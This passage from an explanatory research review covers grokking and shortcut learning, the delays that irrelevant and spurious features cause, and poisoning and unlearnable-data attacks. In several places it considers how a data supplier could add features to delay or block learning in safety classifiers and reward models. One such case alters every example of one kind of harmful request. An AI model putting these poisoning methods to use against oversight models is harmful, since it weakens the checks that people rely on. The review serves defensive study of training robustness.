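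*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) studied almost the same data as Gning and Dohmatob, with one informative direction and random noise in all the others. It used the logistic loss, which rewards a model for classifying each example correctly and confidently. With this loss, the critical ratio of noise features to examples falls from 1 to 1/2.

The two losses differ because bringing the squared loss to zero requires the noise features to reproduce n exact numbers, which generally takes n features, while separating the labels only requires them to get n signs right. A theorem that Wendel published in 1962 implies that, for a large data set, random noise in d dimensions can almost always separate the labels if d is greater than n/2, and almost never if d is smaller. With 400 examples, his formula gives a probability of separation of about 2 percent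 at d = 180 and about 98 percent at d = 220.

The model of Beck and colleagues overfits permanently above the critical ratio and always generalizes perfectly in the end below it. Just below the ratio, the noise features can almost separate the labels, and training stays near that false solution for a very long time. With ordinary gradient descent, a long delay also required noise that was strong compared with the informative feature. Even then, test accuracy began to rise at the start of training, unlike in typical grokking. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, test accuracy first stayed at chance, as it did for Power and colleagues, and the noise no longer had to be strong.

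The worked example depends heavily on the choice of loss. A plain linear model trained with the logistic loss would be exactly at its critical ratio of 1/2 with 200 nuisance features, and it would overfit permanently with 360, even without weight decay. Safety classifiers and reward models usually train on a logistic-type loss, so 1/2 may be the more relevant warning sign, although nobody has shown that either ratio carries over to large networks.

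Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near critical points like these, but it can also happen away from them. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) found that generalization was delayed in data with a fixed margin between the classes because the classes had unequal numbers of examples closest to the boundary.

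### The ratio and the missing search

In Gning and Dohmatob's formulas, the wait depends on d and n only through their ratio. If a developer facing 360 nuisance features collects 720 examples instead of 400, the wait falls from about 3,100 units back to about 510. Collecting more data therefore directly shortens the wait, provided that the new examples don't introduce new nuisance features.

An attacker would have to add nuisance features in proportion to the size of the data set. To match the case of 360 features and 400 examples, a data set of 100,000 preference comparisons would need 90,000 independent random numbers attached to every comparison, and anyone who opened the file would notice them. A single random session code would be far too little if the model used it as one number. However, a neural network can build many features from a few inputs. If it treats each code as a separate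 symbol, a different code on each record gives it as many features as there are examples. The effective number of nuisance features in a real data set may therefore be much larger than the number of irrelevant fields, and it is hard to measure.

By design, the model also omits the search that sparse parity requires. Its core feature is already a single input with its own weight, so training only has to increase that weight. A network that starts without the core feature would be delayed both by finding it and by increasing its weight.

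A large pretrained model may be closer to the simpler case, because it may already compute something like whether an answer's medical facts are right. Training on preference comparisons would then mainly have to increase the weight on that feature. The delay would depend on how strong the feature is at the start and on the number of examples for each distraction.

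## What else sets the delay, and when it never ends

Besides irrelevant inputs, the delay depends on choices made by whoever supplies the data and whoever runs the training. The supplier decides how many examples there are, what each one contains and often how it is encoded. The trainer chooses the model, its starting weights, the weight decay, the learning rate (which scales each adjustment of the weights) and when to stop. In most of the experiments below, the amount of data determines whether a model can learn the rule at all, and the trainer's settings mostly determine how long that takes.

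### Too little data for the rule to win

In the thirty-digit task, weight decay moved the network from memorization to the rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains when weight decay has this effect. In the paper, a circuit is a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into answers. Training rewards confident right answers, which require large output scores. Large scores normally require large weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. When two circuits both fit the data, training gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

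On this account, a network groks if a generalizing circuit exists and is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but grows more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked this in a toy model where training adjusted only the strengths of two ready-made circuits, and test error fell late, as in grokking. When they made the generalizing circuit less efficient, test error never fell. When both circuits grew at the same speed, there was no delay.

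The number of examples determines which circuit is more efficient. The memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while the rule already covers it. Memorization therefore becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, and at some critical size the two circuits are equally efficient. Below that size, weight decay favors memorization, and longer training doesn't lead to generalization.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which follow no rule. These networks needed larger weights to produce a given output score as the number of examples grew, while the weights needed in networks that had learned the rule stayed the same size. Efficiency also varied a lot with the random starting weights, so the critical size differs from run to run.

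Near the critical size, a network can settle on a mixture of the two circuits. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly ended with partial generalization, and the example they show reached 83 percent test accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs, or improved in several stages, before they generalized fully. A developer who saw test accuracy hold at 83 percent would probably blame a hard task or noisy labels rather than a delay that hadn't ended.

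A network can also lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full data set until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on a smaller part of it. Test accuracy stayed high if that part was large enough and fell almost to zero if it was too small, with a sharp transition in between. The strength of weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy. They call this loss of generalization ungrokking. Removing old examples is enough to cause it, without adding false labels or new examples.

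This may be the grokking result most relevant to careless data handling. A developer might train a safety classifier on a large data set and then keep training it on a small batch of recent labels. However, the arithmetic networks lost the rule after training to convergence with weight decay, and a short update might stop long before convergence.

The experiments did not add irrelevant inputs. If random bits make training examples easier to tell apart, those examples should also be easier to memorize, which would raise the critical size. Gning and Dohmatob's linear model behaves this way. Without weight decay, it learns the rule only when examples outnumber nuisance features. Adding random bits could then make a previously sufficient data set too small, and the delay would never end.

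This theory's main weakness is that it relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues saw grokking without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

### Weight decay and learning rate

When the data are sufficient, a trainer would like to know how long the wait will be. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula from the observation that memorizing networks often have larger weights than networks that use the rule. Let V be the sum of the squares of all the weights, λ the weight decay and η the learning rate. Weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of every weight at each step, so V falls roughly exponentially, at a rate γ proportional to ηλ. If V is V₁ when the network has memorized its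 data and V₂ after it has generalized, the delay is roughly

(1/γ) · log(V₁/V₂)

Doubling either the weight decay or the learning rate should therefore halve the delay, provided V₁ and V₂ stay the same.

The paper reports 293 training runs, most of them on addition modulo 97 with half of all possible pairs of numbers as training data. With the standard settings, V fell from about 3,900 to about 300, and networks generalized about 1,000 steps after they memorized the data. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed only the weight decay.

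| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

For weight decay λ between 0.1 and 1, a straight line in 1/λ explains 97 percent of the variation in time to generalization among 40 runs. The time fell sixfold rather than tenfold over this range, partly because stronger weight decay also changed V₁ and V₂. The failures at the two ends of the table probably have different causes. With a weight decay of 2 or more, the penalty was so strong that it interfered with fitting the data. With 0.01, the same line predicts generalization after about 120,000 steps, but the runs ended after 15,000, so they may have been too short.

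The evidence on the learning rate is less consistent. A straight line in 1/η explained 92 percent of the variation among about 25 runs, but the relationship was much steeper than inverse proportion. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 20 raised the average time from 840 steps to 100,350, a factor of about 120. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, reports an exponent of 1.02, almost exact inverse proportion.

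The formula is less accurate when the task changes. Networks that learned multiplication modulo 97 had a V₁ of about 9,600, against 4,300 for addition. After allowing for the difference in V₂, the formula predicts that the delay for multiplication should be about a fifth longer, but it was 3.5 times as long. Truong and colleagues present the longer delay as support for the law, but the formula leaves most of the increase unexplained.

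The first-passage paper reports a stricter test because it predicts the delay in new runs. The researchers used one group of runs to set two constants, including the value of V at which networks generalize. They then predicted the delay in 26 other runs with different learning rates and weight decays. Although the delays varied by a factor of 41, the average error was 17.7 percent, about as large as the chance variation between runs with identical settings. When they changed the modulus to 53, the average error was 67 percent.

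A trainer can therefore predict the effect of changing these settings fairly well, at least for this task, but not the effect of changing the data. The prediction also requires at least one run that has already generalized, and a trainer who wonders whether the delay will ever end doesn't have one.

### Holding the weights large

In the first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues tested whether a fall in the weight norm (the square root of V) causes generalization or only precedes it. At the moment of memorization, they froze the norm in three networks, removed weight decay from three others, and let three more continue normally. All three that continued normally generalized, and none of the others did.

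Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, instead held the norm at several levels. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59. Without this constraint, the network generalized when its norm had fallen to about 55. To hold the norm fixed, they rescaled all the weights after every step, keeping it at a chosen percentage of 55.

| Norm, as a share of its usual value at generalization | Median step at which networks generalized |
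|---|---|
| 85% | 1,492 |
| 100% | 4,077 |
| 115% | 13,426 |
| 130% | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at all of these levels, so no particular norm is necessary. But the level strongly affected the time to generalize. Up to 125 percent, each additional 10 percentage points roughly doubled that time, while an eightfold change in the learning rate typically changed it only about twofold. Rescaling the weights once and then leaving them unconstrained had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual path.

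At 130 percent, no network had generalized by step 20,000. The group had used that limit in an earlier report and concluded that a high norm prevents generalization. With a longer limit, the group found that a high norm only delayed it, and the three networks with frozen norms might also have generalized later. Researchers who report a failure to generalize may often have just stopped training too soon.

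This effect also depends on the architecture. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale internal signals to a standard size, so the size of the weights before them matters much less. In a small transformer with such layers, holding any one group of weights at a high norm at most roughly doubled the delay. Large language models usually have these layers, so a trainer shouldn't expect their total weight norm to predict a delay.

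### Parity without a delay

The same group's results on sparse parity seem to contradict the earlier experiments. In the delay-law paper, Truong and colleagues trained 15 networks on strings of 20, 30 or 40 bits with three relevant bits, and none showed a delay. On 40 bits, validation accuracy passed 95 percent an average of about 120 steps before training accuracy did. The first-passage paper also found no delay in three runs with 20 bits. Yet Merrill and colleagues saw clear grokking when they used 1,000 training strings of 40 bits, with three relevant bits.

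The researchers attribute the missing delay to the weights. V was 1.6 to 2 times larger at the end of training than when the networks first fitted their data, so there was no large memorizing solution to shrink. This fits their formula but doesn't explain why the networks never found such a solution.

The amount of data is the most likely reason. The delay-law paper calls the data for these runs abundant, but its description of the experiment gives no number. With enough strings, training and test accuracy rise together, as they did when Barak and colleagues used fresh examples at every step. Strong weight decay may also have contributed. The parity runs used a weight decay of 1, and on modular addition a weight decay of 2 was enough to leave V no larger after memorization than at the end.

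Truong, Doan and colleagues later did observe grokking on parity, at a norm that shifted with the amount of training data. The task can therefore produce a delay in their experiments too. Repeating the 15 runs with only 1,000 strings would be a simple way to settle the matter.

In the 40-bit runs, 37 of the 40 inputs were irrelevant, and the delay was still zero. An attacker who adds irrelevant inputs but leaves the developer with plenty of examples may therefore not delay generalization at all.

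### Model size

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small transformers learning division modulo a prime can generalize without delay even when they are large enough to memorize their training data. They estimated that each weight could store about 0.785 bits. By that estimate, some of the models that generalized without delay had more than enough capacity for the whole training set.

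Learning speed affected the delay more than capacity did. For each model, the researchers measured how many epochs it took to generalize on the real task and how many it took to memorize the same number of random answers. Small models generalized faster than they memorized. As models grew, memorization sped up more than generalization, and consistent delays began near the size at which memorization became faster. The predicted and observed sizes ranked the ten primes tested in almost the same order, although delays typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted.

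Song and Ye also fitted curves to the two times. For modulus 113, their published constants make the curves cross near 250,000 weights and again near 5 million, so by these fits a large enough model would again generalize before it memorized. For larger primes, which have larger tables and so more training data, the crossings move closer together, and above about 168 they disappear. Song and Ye then tested larger primes and still found some consistent delays at 173, 181 and 191, but at 193, 197 and 199 no model size produced a delay in all ten runs.

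These results don't support a simple rule for choosing a smaller or larger model. Like the parity results, they suggest that more data can remove the delay at every model size. The models were tiny and learned arithmetic from scratch, so the crossing points are weak evidence about a language model with billions of weights.

### Lazy and rich training

Shrinking weights cannot be the whole explanation, because some networks grok while their weights grow. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) showed this in a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The paper distinguishes lazy training, in which a network keeps the internal features it started with and learns only how to combine them, from rich training, in which it changes the features themselves.

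On this account, a network groks if it starts in lazy training, with features that suit the task badly, and only later enters rich training. There must also be enough examples for rich training to succeed but too few for lazy training to succeed.

In their main example, each input is a list of D random numbers, and the correct output depends only on the square of one weighted sum of them, so all the other directions are irrelevant. Lazy training needs on the order of D² examples, while rich training can succeed with on the order of D. Increasing D from 100 to 1,000 thus raises the requirement for lazy training about a hundredfold and the requirement for rich training only about tenfold. A data supplier who adds irrelevant inputs can therefore widen the range of data set sizes in which a delay is possible.

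The trainer can make the network less lazy by multiplying its output by a smaller constant or by starting with smaller weights. Kumar and colleagues found that reducing the output scale shortened the delay and could remove it, including in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. They think earlier researchers linked large weights to grokking mainly because large starting weights make training lazy.

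### Borrowing features from a weaker model

If slow feature learning causes a delay, a trainer could supply better features from the start. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) first tested how much the input representation matters by training the same kind of network on addition modulo 113 with four representations of the numbers. The network grokked when the numbers were arbitrary symbols and improved steadily when they were binary digits. When they were represented as waves suited to modular addition, it memorized and generalized at the same time.

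The fourth representation came from a general-purpose OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers, and the network also grokked with it. So features learned from large amounts of text don't automatically remove the delay. They have to suit the task. Binary digits, for example, helped with addition but didn't remove the delay for multiplication.

Xu and colleagues propose a method called GrokTransfer. The trainer starts with a small, weak model and trains it until it generalizes at least partly. The trainer then copies the small model's embedding, the part that turns inputs into internal features, into the larger model as a starting point and trains the larger model as usual.

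Xu and colleagues tried this on a task with only 400 training examples, each with 80,000 inputs. Two inputs determined the label, and the other 79,998 were weak noise. An ordinary network with 2,048 hidden units fitted the training data by epoch 5 but began to generalize only around epoch 80. A network with three hidden units could reach at most 75 percent accuracy, but its weights singled out the two relevant inputs. Its embedding reduced each example to three numbers in which the signal was much stronger than the noise. They proved that, under assumptions based on what they observed in the small network, a large network with this embedding fits the training data and generalizes almost perfectly after a single step.

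The method also worked on parity with 37 irrelevant bits. The weak model also had a delay, but it only had to reach 70 percent test accuracy. The larger model then improved steadily. For an eight-layer transformer on modular addition, both steps took about 74 seconds in total, versus 393 seconds for ordinary training.

These results favor the trainer most, since the method nearly eliminated delays in tasks consisting mostly of noise. But the weak model has to generalize first. When Xu and colleagues copied embeddings from earlier in its training, the larger model did not generalize both well and promptly. The method thus shifts the delay to a model that takes less compute to train, and if the data set is below the critical size, the weak model may never learn anything worth copying.

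More weight decay shortened the delay on modular addition up to a point, but in Gning and Dohmatob's model it could make the failure to generalize permanent when there were many nuisance features. Varma and colleagues found that the strength of weight decay did not change how much data a network needed to keep the rule. A trainer with too little data can collect more or remove irrelevant inputs, but cannot count on any of these settings to make up for the shortage.

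The trainer also has to notice the delay. Xu and colleagues used the weak model's accuracy on held-out data to decide when to copy its embedding. If the training and held-out data share a spurious feature, it could raise that accuracy too early, and the trainer would then copy features that favor the wrong rule.

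## Irrelevant features that predict the label

Unlike random bits, a spurious feature gives the model a second rule that works on most of the data, including the held-out data. Researchers call reliance on such a rule shortcut learning. A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of images in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) reports that an ordinary image network trained on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 98 percent, but only 81 percent on the worst combination of bird and background. A developer who looked only at the average would think the network had almost finished learning.

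### Two rules in the same data

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built data sets from two known rules, a core function and a spurious function. Each example is a string of bits. One group of bits determines the core function, which always equals the label. A separate group determines the spurious function, and the remaining bits are random. The correlation strength λ (not the weight decay λ in earlier formulas) is the share of examples on which the two functions agree. At λ = 0.5, the spurious function carries no information about the label. At λ = 0.9, a model that uses only the spurious function is right on 90 percent of examples.

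Some of the data sets used parities, and others used staircase functions, which add up the parities of the first bit, the first two bits, the first three bits and so on, and take the sign of the total. A network can learn a staircase one step at a time, which is closer to how networks learn real data than learning a parity is. The spurious function was usually simpler than the core function. For example, the spurious function might be a parity of 4 bits and the core function a parity of 10.

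The network had two layers and 100 hidden units, and it trained on fresh examples at every step. To find out which function it followed, the researchers tested it on balanced data, where the two functions agree only half the time. They measured its core correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match with the core function, and counted the epochs until the correlation reached 0.95 (97.5 percent accuracy).

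Simpler spurious functions caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core function delayed learning substantially. Correlation strength made little difference up to about λ = 0.8, but training time rose steeply beyond that. Even at λ = 0.99, when only one example in a hundred contradicted the spurious rule, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly.

That result depends on an unlimited supply of examples. With a fixed set of 20,000 strings, many parity runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

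Training on fresh examples again produces no grokking gap. While the network uses only the spurious function, its accuracy stays near λ on both the training data and held-out data from the same source. If λ is 90 percent, a developer might mistake that for the best possible accuracy and stop training.

Learning the core function did not erase the spurious one. Some hidden units developed large weights on the spurious bits early and kept them, while other units later learned the core bits. The spurious units faded when λ was about 0.6 but persisted when λ was high, even with a penalty on the weights. Qiu and colleagues' formula for the loss suggests that, until the network is fully confident in the core function, some reliance on the spurious one still lowers the loss by adding confidence on most examples. They expect this reliance to vanish as confidence approaches certainty, but by their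 formula it levels off at half its original strength.

### Why the simpler rule gets ahead

A small example shows how large the advantage of a simpler parity can be. Suppose each string has 15 bits. The label is the parity of four of them, the spurious function is the parity of two others, and nine are random. Consider a hidden unit whose starting weights are all +1, so that it is active when more than half of the bits are +1. At the first step, gradient descent pushes the weights on the core and spurious bits slightly differently from those on the random bits. Qiu and colleagues derived the size of that difference for each group:

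core bits: ½ · |ξ₃ − ξ₅|

spurious bits: (λ − ½) · |ξ₁ − ξ₃|

ξₖ is the correlation between a majority vote of all 15 bits and the parity of k of them. The values are ξ₁ = 0.209, ξ₃ = −0.016 and ξ₅ = 0.004, so a majority vote correlates much more weakly with a parity of several bits than with a single bit. The push on each core bit is therefore about 0.010. At λ = 0.9, the push on each spurious bit is about 0.090, or 8.8 times as strong. If the label were the parity of six bits instead of four, the ratio would be 26.

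Correlation alone would not give the spurious feature this lead. If both parities had the same number of bits, the push on the spurious bits would be 2λ − 1 times the push on the core bits, and 2λ − 1 is less than 1 unless the correlation is perfect.

Once the network has learned the spurious feature, that feature also slows learning of the core function. The best prediction from the spurious bits alone gives probability λ to the answer they indicate, which removes much of the error the network would otherwise have used to learn the core function. Qiu and colleagues showed that the gradient towards the core function falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size, as long as the rest of the network still contributes almost nothing to the output. The table applies both formulas to the 15-bit example.

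| λ | Initial push on spurious bits, relative to core bits | Core gradient left after the network learns the spurious parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 9.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 10.8 | 4% |
| 1 | 11 | 0% |

The last column fits the threshold in the experiments fairly well, since little of the gradient disappears until λ is about 0.8. The mechanism also resembles Gning and Dohmatob's model, in which fitting nuisance features removes the training error that would have made the core weight grow. But in their model test accuracy stays near chance during the delay, whereas here it is already close to λ.

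### Theorems about early training

Fazla and Hashemi proved a more general result about which feature dominates at the start. Let α be the share of training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let βₛ and β꜀ be the strengths of the spurious and core features. Their condition is

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

When this condition holds, the model initially leans towards the right answer on examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and towards the wrong answer on the rest. The spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature when α = 0.95, but twice as strong when α = 0.75. The 15-bit example has the same form, with a spurious parity 11 times as strong as the core one.

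The theorem's assumptions limit what we can conclude from it about a delay. It assumes lazy training, in which the network's internal features stay nearly fixed, so it does not cover a later stage in which the network builds the core feature. It also assumes that the data come from a simplified statistical model with cleanly separated core and spurious parts. The initial period could be very short. The paper deliberately leaves the two strengths undefined, so nobody can check the condition on a real data set before training.

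In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a network whose internal features change during training. The label is the parity of two bits, and a third bit usually agrees with it. They proved that the network learns the third bit first and exponentially fast. After as many steps as it would need to learn the parity if the third bit were absent, the network is right on almost every example where that bit agrees with the label and wrong on almost every example where it doesn't.

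The theorem covers only that fixed number of steps, so it need not contradict the finding that networks learn the core function even at λ = 0.99. It also applies only if the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. In simulations with a larger, fixed share of exceptions, some hidden units began to learn the parity around step 500, while others kept relying on the spurious bit.

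### A date in a film review

Language models can also learn a shortcut from very little text. In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) added irrelevant tokens (words or pieces of words) to training examples of one class, then fine-tuned pretrained models on the data using LoRA. This method freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many weights are added.

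In one experiment, a model classified film reviews as negative or positive. Each modified review contained one date at a random position. The researcher then put a date in all 25,000 test reviews, both negative and positive.

| Training data | Reviews classed as negative | Reviews classed as positive |
|---|---|---|
| No added dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in negative reviews | 24,686 | 314 |
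| Dates in positive reviews | 512 | 24,488 |

The date determined about 98 percent of the answers. The token's position did not matter, and country names and pieces of web-page code also worked. A data pipeline could introduce such a token by accident, for example if the examples of one class came from a website that stamps a date on each page. Paraphrasing the training text with a language model or correcting its grammar did not reliably remove the tokens.

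Most of his other experiments measured how much more accurate a model was on test data with the tokens than on clean test data. In one set of runs on the smallest model, he added tokens to half of the samples, in amounts equal to a tenth of each text. At rank 1, the gap was 20.1 percentage points after 500 training steps, 7.0 after 5,000 and 5.3 after 30,000. At rank 64, it started at 7.0 points and ended at 4.3. A model with 24 billion weights had a gap of 12.3 points in a similar test.

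The shrinking gap is weak evidence of a delay in learning the intended rule. The tokens in these tests indicated the correct class, so they could only raise accuracy. A model that already classifies 95 percent of clean reviews correctly can gain at most 5 percentage points from them, even if it would follow a misleading date every time. The gap therefore shrinks as the model gets better at reading reviews, whether or not it relies less on the tokens. The test with dates in every review is more informative because the date often contradicts the text.

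Mateos Salles also reports that a higher rank increases reliance on a spurious token when there are few such tokens and reduces it when there are many. The first effect is less certain, because with single dates in a somewhat larger model, the gap fell slightly, from 4.2 to 3.6 points, as the rank rose.

### Retraining the last layer

If a network has learned both features in separate units, a developer may be able to correct it without retraining it from scratch. In last-layer retraining, the developer freezes everything except the final layer, which combines the internal features into an answer. The developer then refits that layer on a small data set balanced so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

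In the parity experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the average final-layer weight on core units was 1.6 times that on spurious units before retraining and 57 times afterwards. Retraining on the original, unbalanced data raised the ratio only to 3.6 but still made the network more robust. On Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi list a worst-group accuracy of 92 percent for a version of this method, compared with 81 percent for ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66 to 78 percent on a set of car images, but only from 73 to 75 percent on a third image set.

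The method cannot add a core feature that the network never learned. It also requires someone to know or guess which feature is spurious so that they can balance the data. That may be feasible for image backgrounds, but it is harder for a safety classifier whose examples differ in hundreds of incidental ways.

Other methods try to find the exceptions automatically. Just Train Twice, a popular one, trains a model briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. If the early model relies only on the spurious feature, its mistakes will be mostly the exceptions. The method therefore depends on there being a point in training when the network has learned the spurious feature but not the core one. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that if the developer stops training the first model too soon, its mistakes may not match the exceptions at all.

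With parities, where the spurious function was much simpler, Qiu and colleagues found a point in training when the network had learned the spurious function but not yet the core one. With staircases of 10 and 14 bits, trained on a fixed data set, the network learned both functions at the same time. Of the examples that were either selected by the automatic methods or true exceptions, fewer than half were both. The final core correlation was 0.76 for a network trained on balanced data and 0.56 for one trained normally on the biased data. Four correction methods lowered the biased network's correlation to between −0.31 and 0.28, while last-layer retraining on balanced data raised it to 0.62.

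Fazla and Hashemi's own method also starts by training a model to learn the spurious feature quickly. It then selects a tenth of the training data and trains an ordinary network on that tenth. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92 percent on Waterbirds and 84 percent on the car images, but the method could fail in the same way if the spurious feature were as hard to learn as the staircase.

### Delay or replacement

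A spurious feature can permanently replace the intended rule if it agrees with the label on every training example. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other a 1 and a truck. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their answers. Larger networks and several standard robustness techniques did not help. The formula of Qiu and colleagues gives no core gradient at λ = 1 once the network has fully learned the spurious feature, so longer training would not help either.

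Pretraining does not always stop a model from relying on an irrelevant feature. Mateos Salles fine-tuned the image half of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, on photographs of ten kinds of object, with a different patch for each kind. When 75 percent of the training images had a patch, accuracy was at most about 4 points higher with patches than without. When all of them had one, the difference was 77 to 89 points for LoRA, so accuracy on images without patches was below 23 percent and in some runs close to chance. Leaving patches off a quarter of the images was therefore enough to keep the model using the objects, even though no image paired a patch with the wrong label. The training objective also mattered, because fine-tuning all of CLIP to match images with captions left almost no difference between accuracy with and without patches.

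If the data contain some exceptions, and examples and training time are unlimited, the more likely result is a delay. LaBonte and Muthukumar derived the time at which the core feature overtakes the spurious one in a single idealized hidden unit. If the core weight starts at 0.01, reducing the exceptions from 10 percent of the data to 1 percent multiplies this time by about 5, and reducing them to 0.1 percent multiplies it by about 32. The time is finite as long as there are some exceptions. However, Qiu and colleagues note that a small network might have too few units left to learn the core feature.

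The amount of data also affects which rule a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to record the labels given the rule's predictions. Suppose the intended rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a spurious one. If the spurious rule is right 90 percent of the time, it needs about 0.47 extra bits per label, so the intended rule gives the shorter description after about 2,100 examples. That threshold rises to about 12,400 examples if the spurious rule is right 99 percent of the time, and to about 88,000 at 99.9 percent. The theory predicts that a model trained on fewer examples than the threshold will learn the spurious rule.

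Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits in which colour was the simple spurious feature. They varied how hard each feature was to learn and how well it predicted the label. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In another case, more data made the model worse. Small watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but the networks had to learn many watermark patterns. The networks relied on the digit with an intermediate amount of data and switched to the watermarks with more.

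This second case may matter more for oversight data, because human judgements are noisy and the intended rule cannot predict all of them. If a spurious feature such as length also helps predict the raters' errors, collecting more judgements from the same raters could strengthen the model's reliance on that feature.

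## What poisoning and backdoor research shows

Security researchers have studied poisoning for about two decades, so an attack that delays generalization might already exist under another name. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers and sorts the attacks by goal. Besides backdoor attacks, it describes indiscriminate attacks, which are meant to cause errors on ordinary inputs in general, and targeted attacks, which are meant to cause errors on a few chosen inputs. A deliberate delay would be a temporary indiscriminate attack, because the model would do badly on new examples only until it learned the intended rule.

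Few researchers have tried to build such an attack. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that make AI systems slower or more expensive to run. It lists only one whose stated aim is to lengthen training, published by Chen and colleagues in 2023. That attack makes the relevant features harder to learn, and Chen and colleagues tested it on two datasets of small images.

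### Unlearnable data

A much larger literature deals with unlearnable data. These are ordinary examples, usually photographs, with a faint added pattern that a model learns instead of the real content. The aim is often to let people alter their photographs before posting them, so that the photographs are useless to companies that collect training data without permission.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and ships. They altered the training photographs too faintly for people to see and tested the trained networks on unaltered ones. An 18-layer network scored about 95 percent after normal training, and guessing would score 10 percent. After training on the altered photographs, the network scored 19.9 percent when each photograph had its own pattern and 16.4 percent when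 all the photographs in a class shared one.

They also tried random noise. The network learned almost normally when each photograph had its own noise, but it stopped learning anything useful after about 15 epochs when every photograph in a class had the same noise. The first kind of noise is a nuisance feature and the second is a spurious one, so only the spurious feature did serious harm in this experiment. The random bits in the concealment experiments were also nuisance features, but they made up most of the input, whereas this noise was very faint.

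The designed patterns that differ between photographs are harder to classify. No pattern repeats, but the method uses the label to compute each one, so together they can still carry information about the label. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) describes the reason for their success as still unclear, but reports that the effective patterns consistently reduce the information shared between a network's features for clean and altered images.

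The attack depends heavily on altering all the data. The table shows the network's test accuracy when Huang and colleagues gave individual patterns to only some of the photographs.

| Share of photographs altered | Trained on all photographs | Trained on the clean ones only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

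Even with 80 percent of the photographs altered, the network learned the classes from the other 20 percent, and the altered photographs helped slightly. Results for other methods vary. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 91.2 percent accuracy from training on the clean half of a dataset alone, and adding the altered half lowered accuracy by 21.5 points, to 69.7 percent. But *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) found that existing methods generally weaken when part of the data is clean.

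An attacker can get around this limit by altering every example of one class. When Huang and colleagues added the same pattern to all the bird photographs, the network misclassified almost every bird but did about as well as before on the other classes. A supplier who provided every example of one kind of harmful request might be able to do the same to a safety classifier. If those requests made up 1 percent of the test data, average accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point.

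Pretraining weakens the effect considerably. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from networks already trained on a large image collection. When trained with the patterns of Huang and colleagues, such a network reached 61.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.1 percent when trained on clean data. Its training and test accuracy rose together, with no sign of a grokking gap. Test accuracy fell steadily as the researchers replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, so the pretrained features seem to let the network learn the real content. The researchers also designed patterns to work against pretrained networks, and these lowered accuracy to between 14 and 22 percent in four networks. Pretraining may therefore protect better against accidental patterns than against an attacker who expects it.

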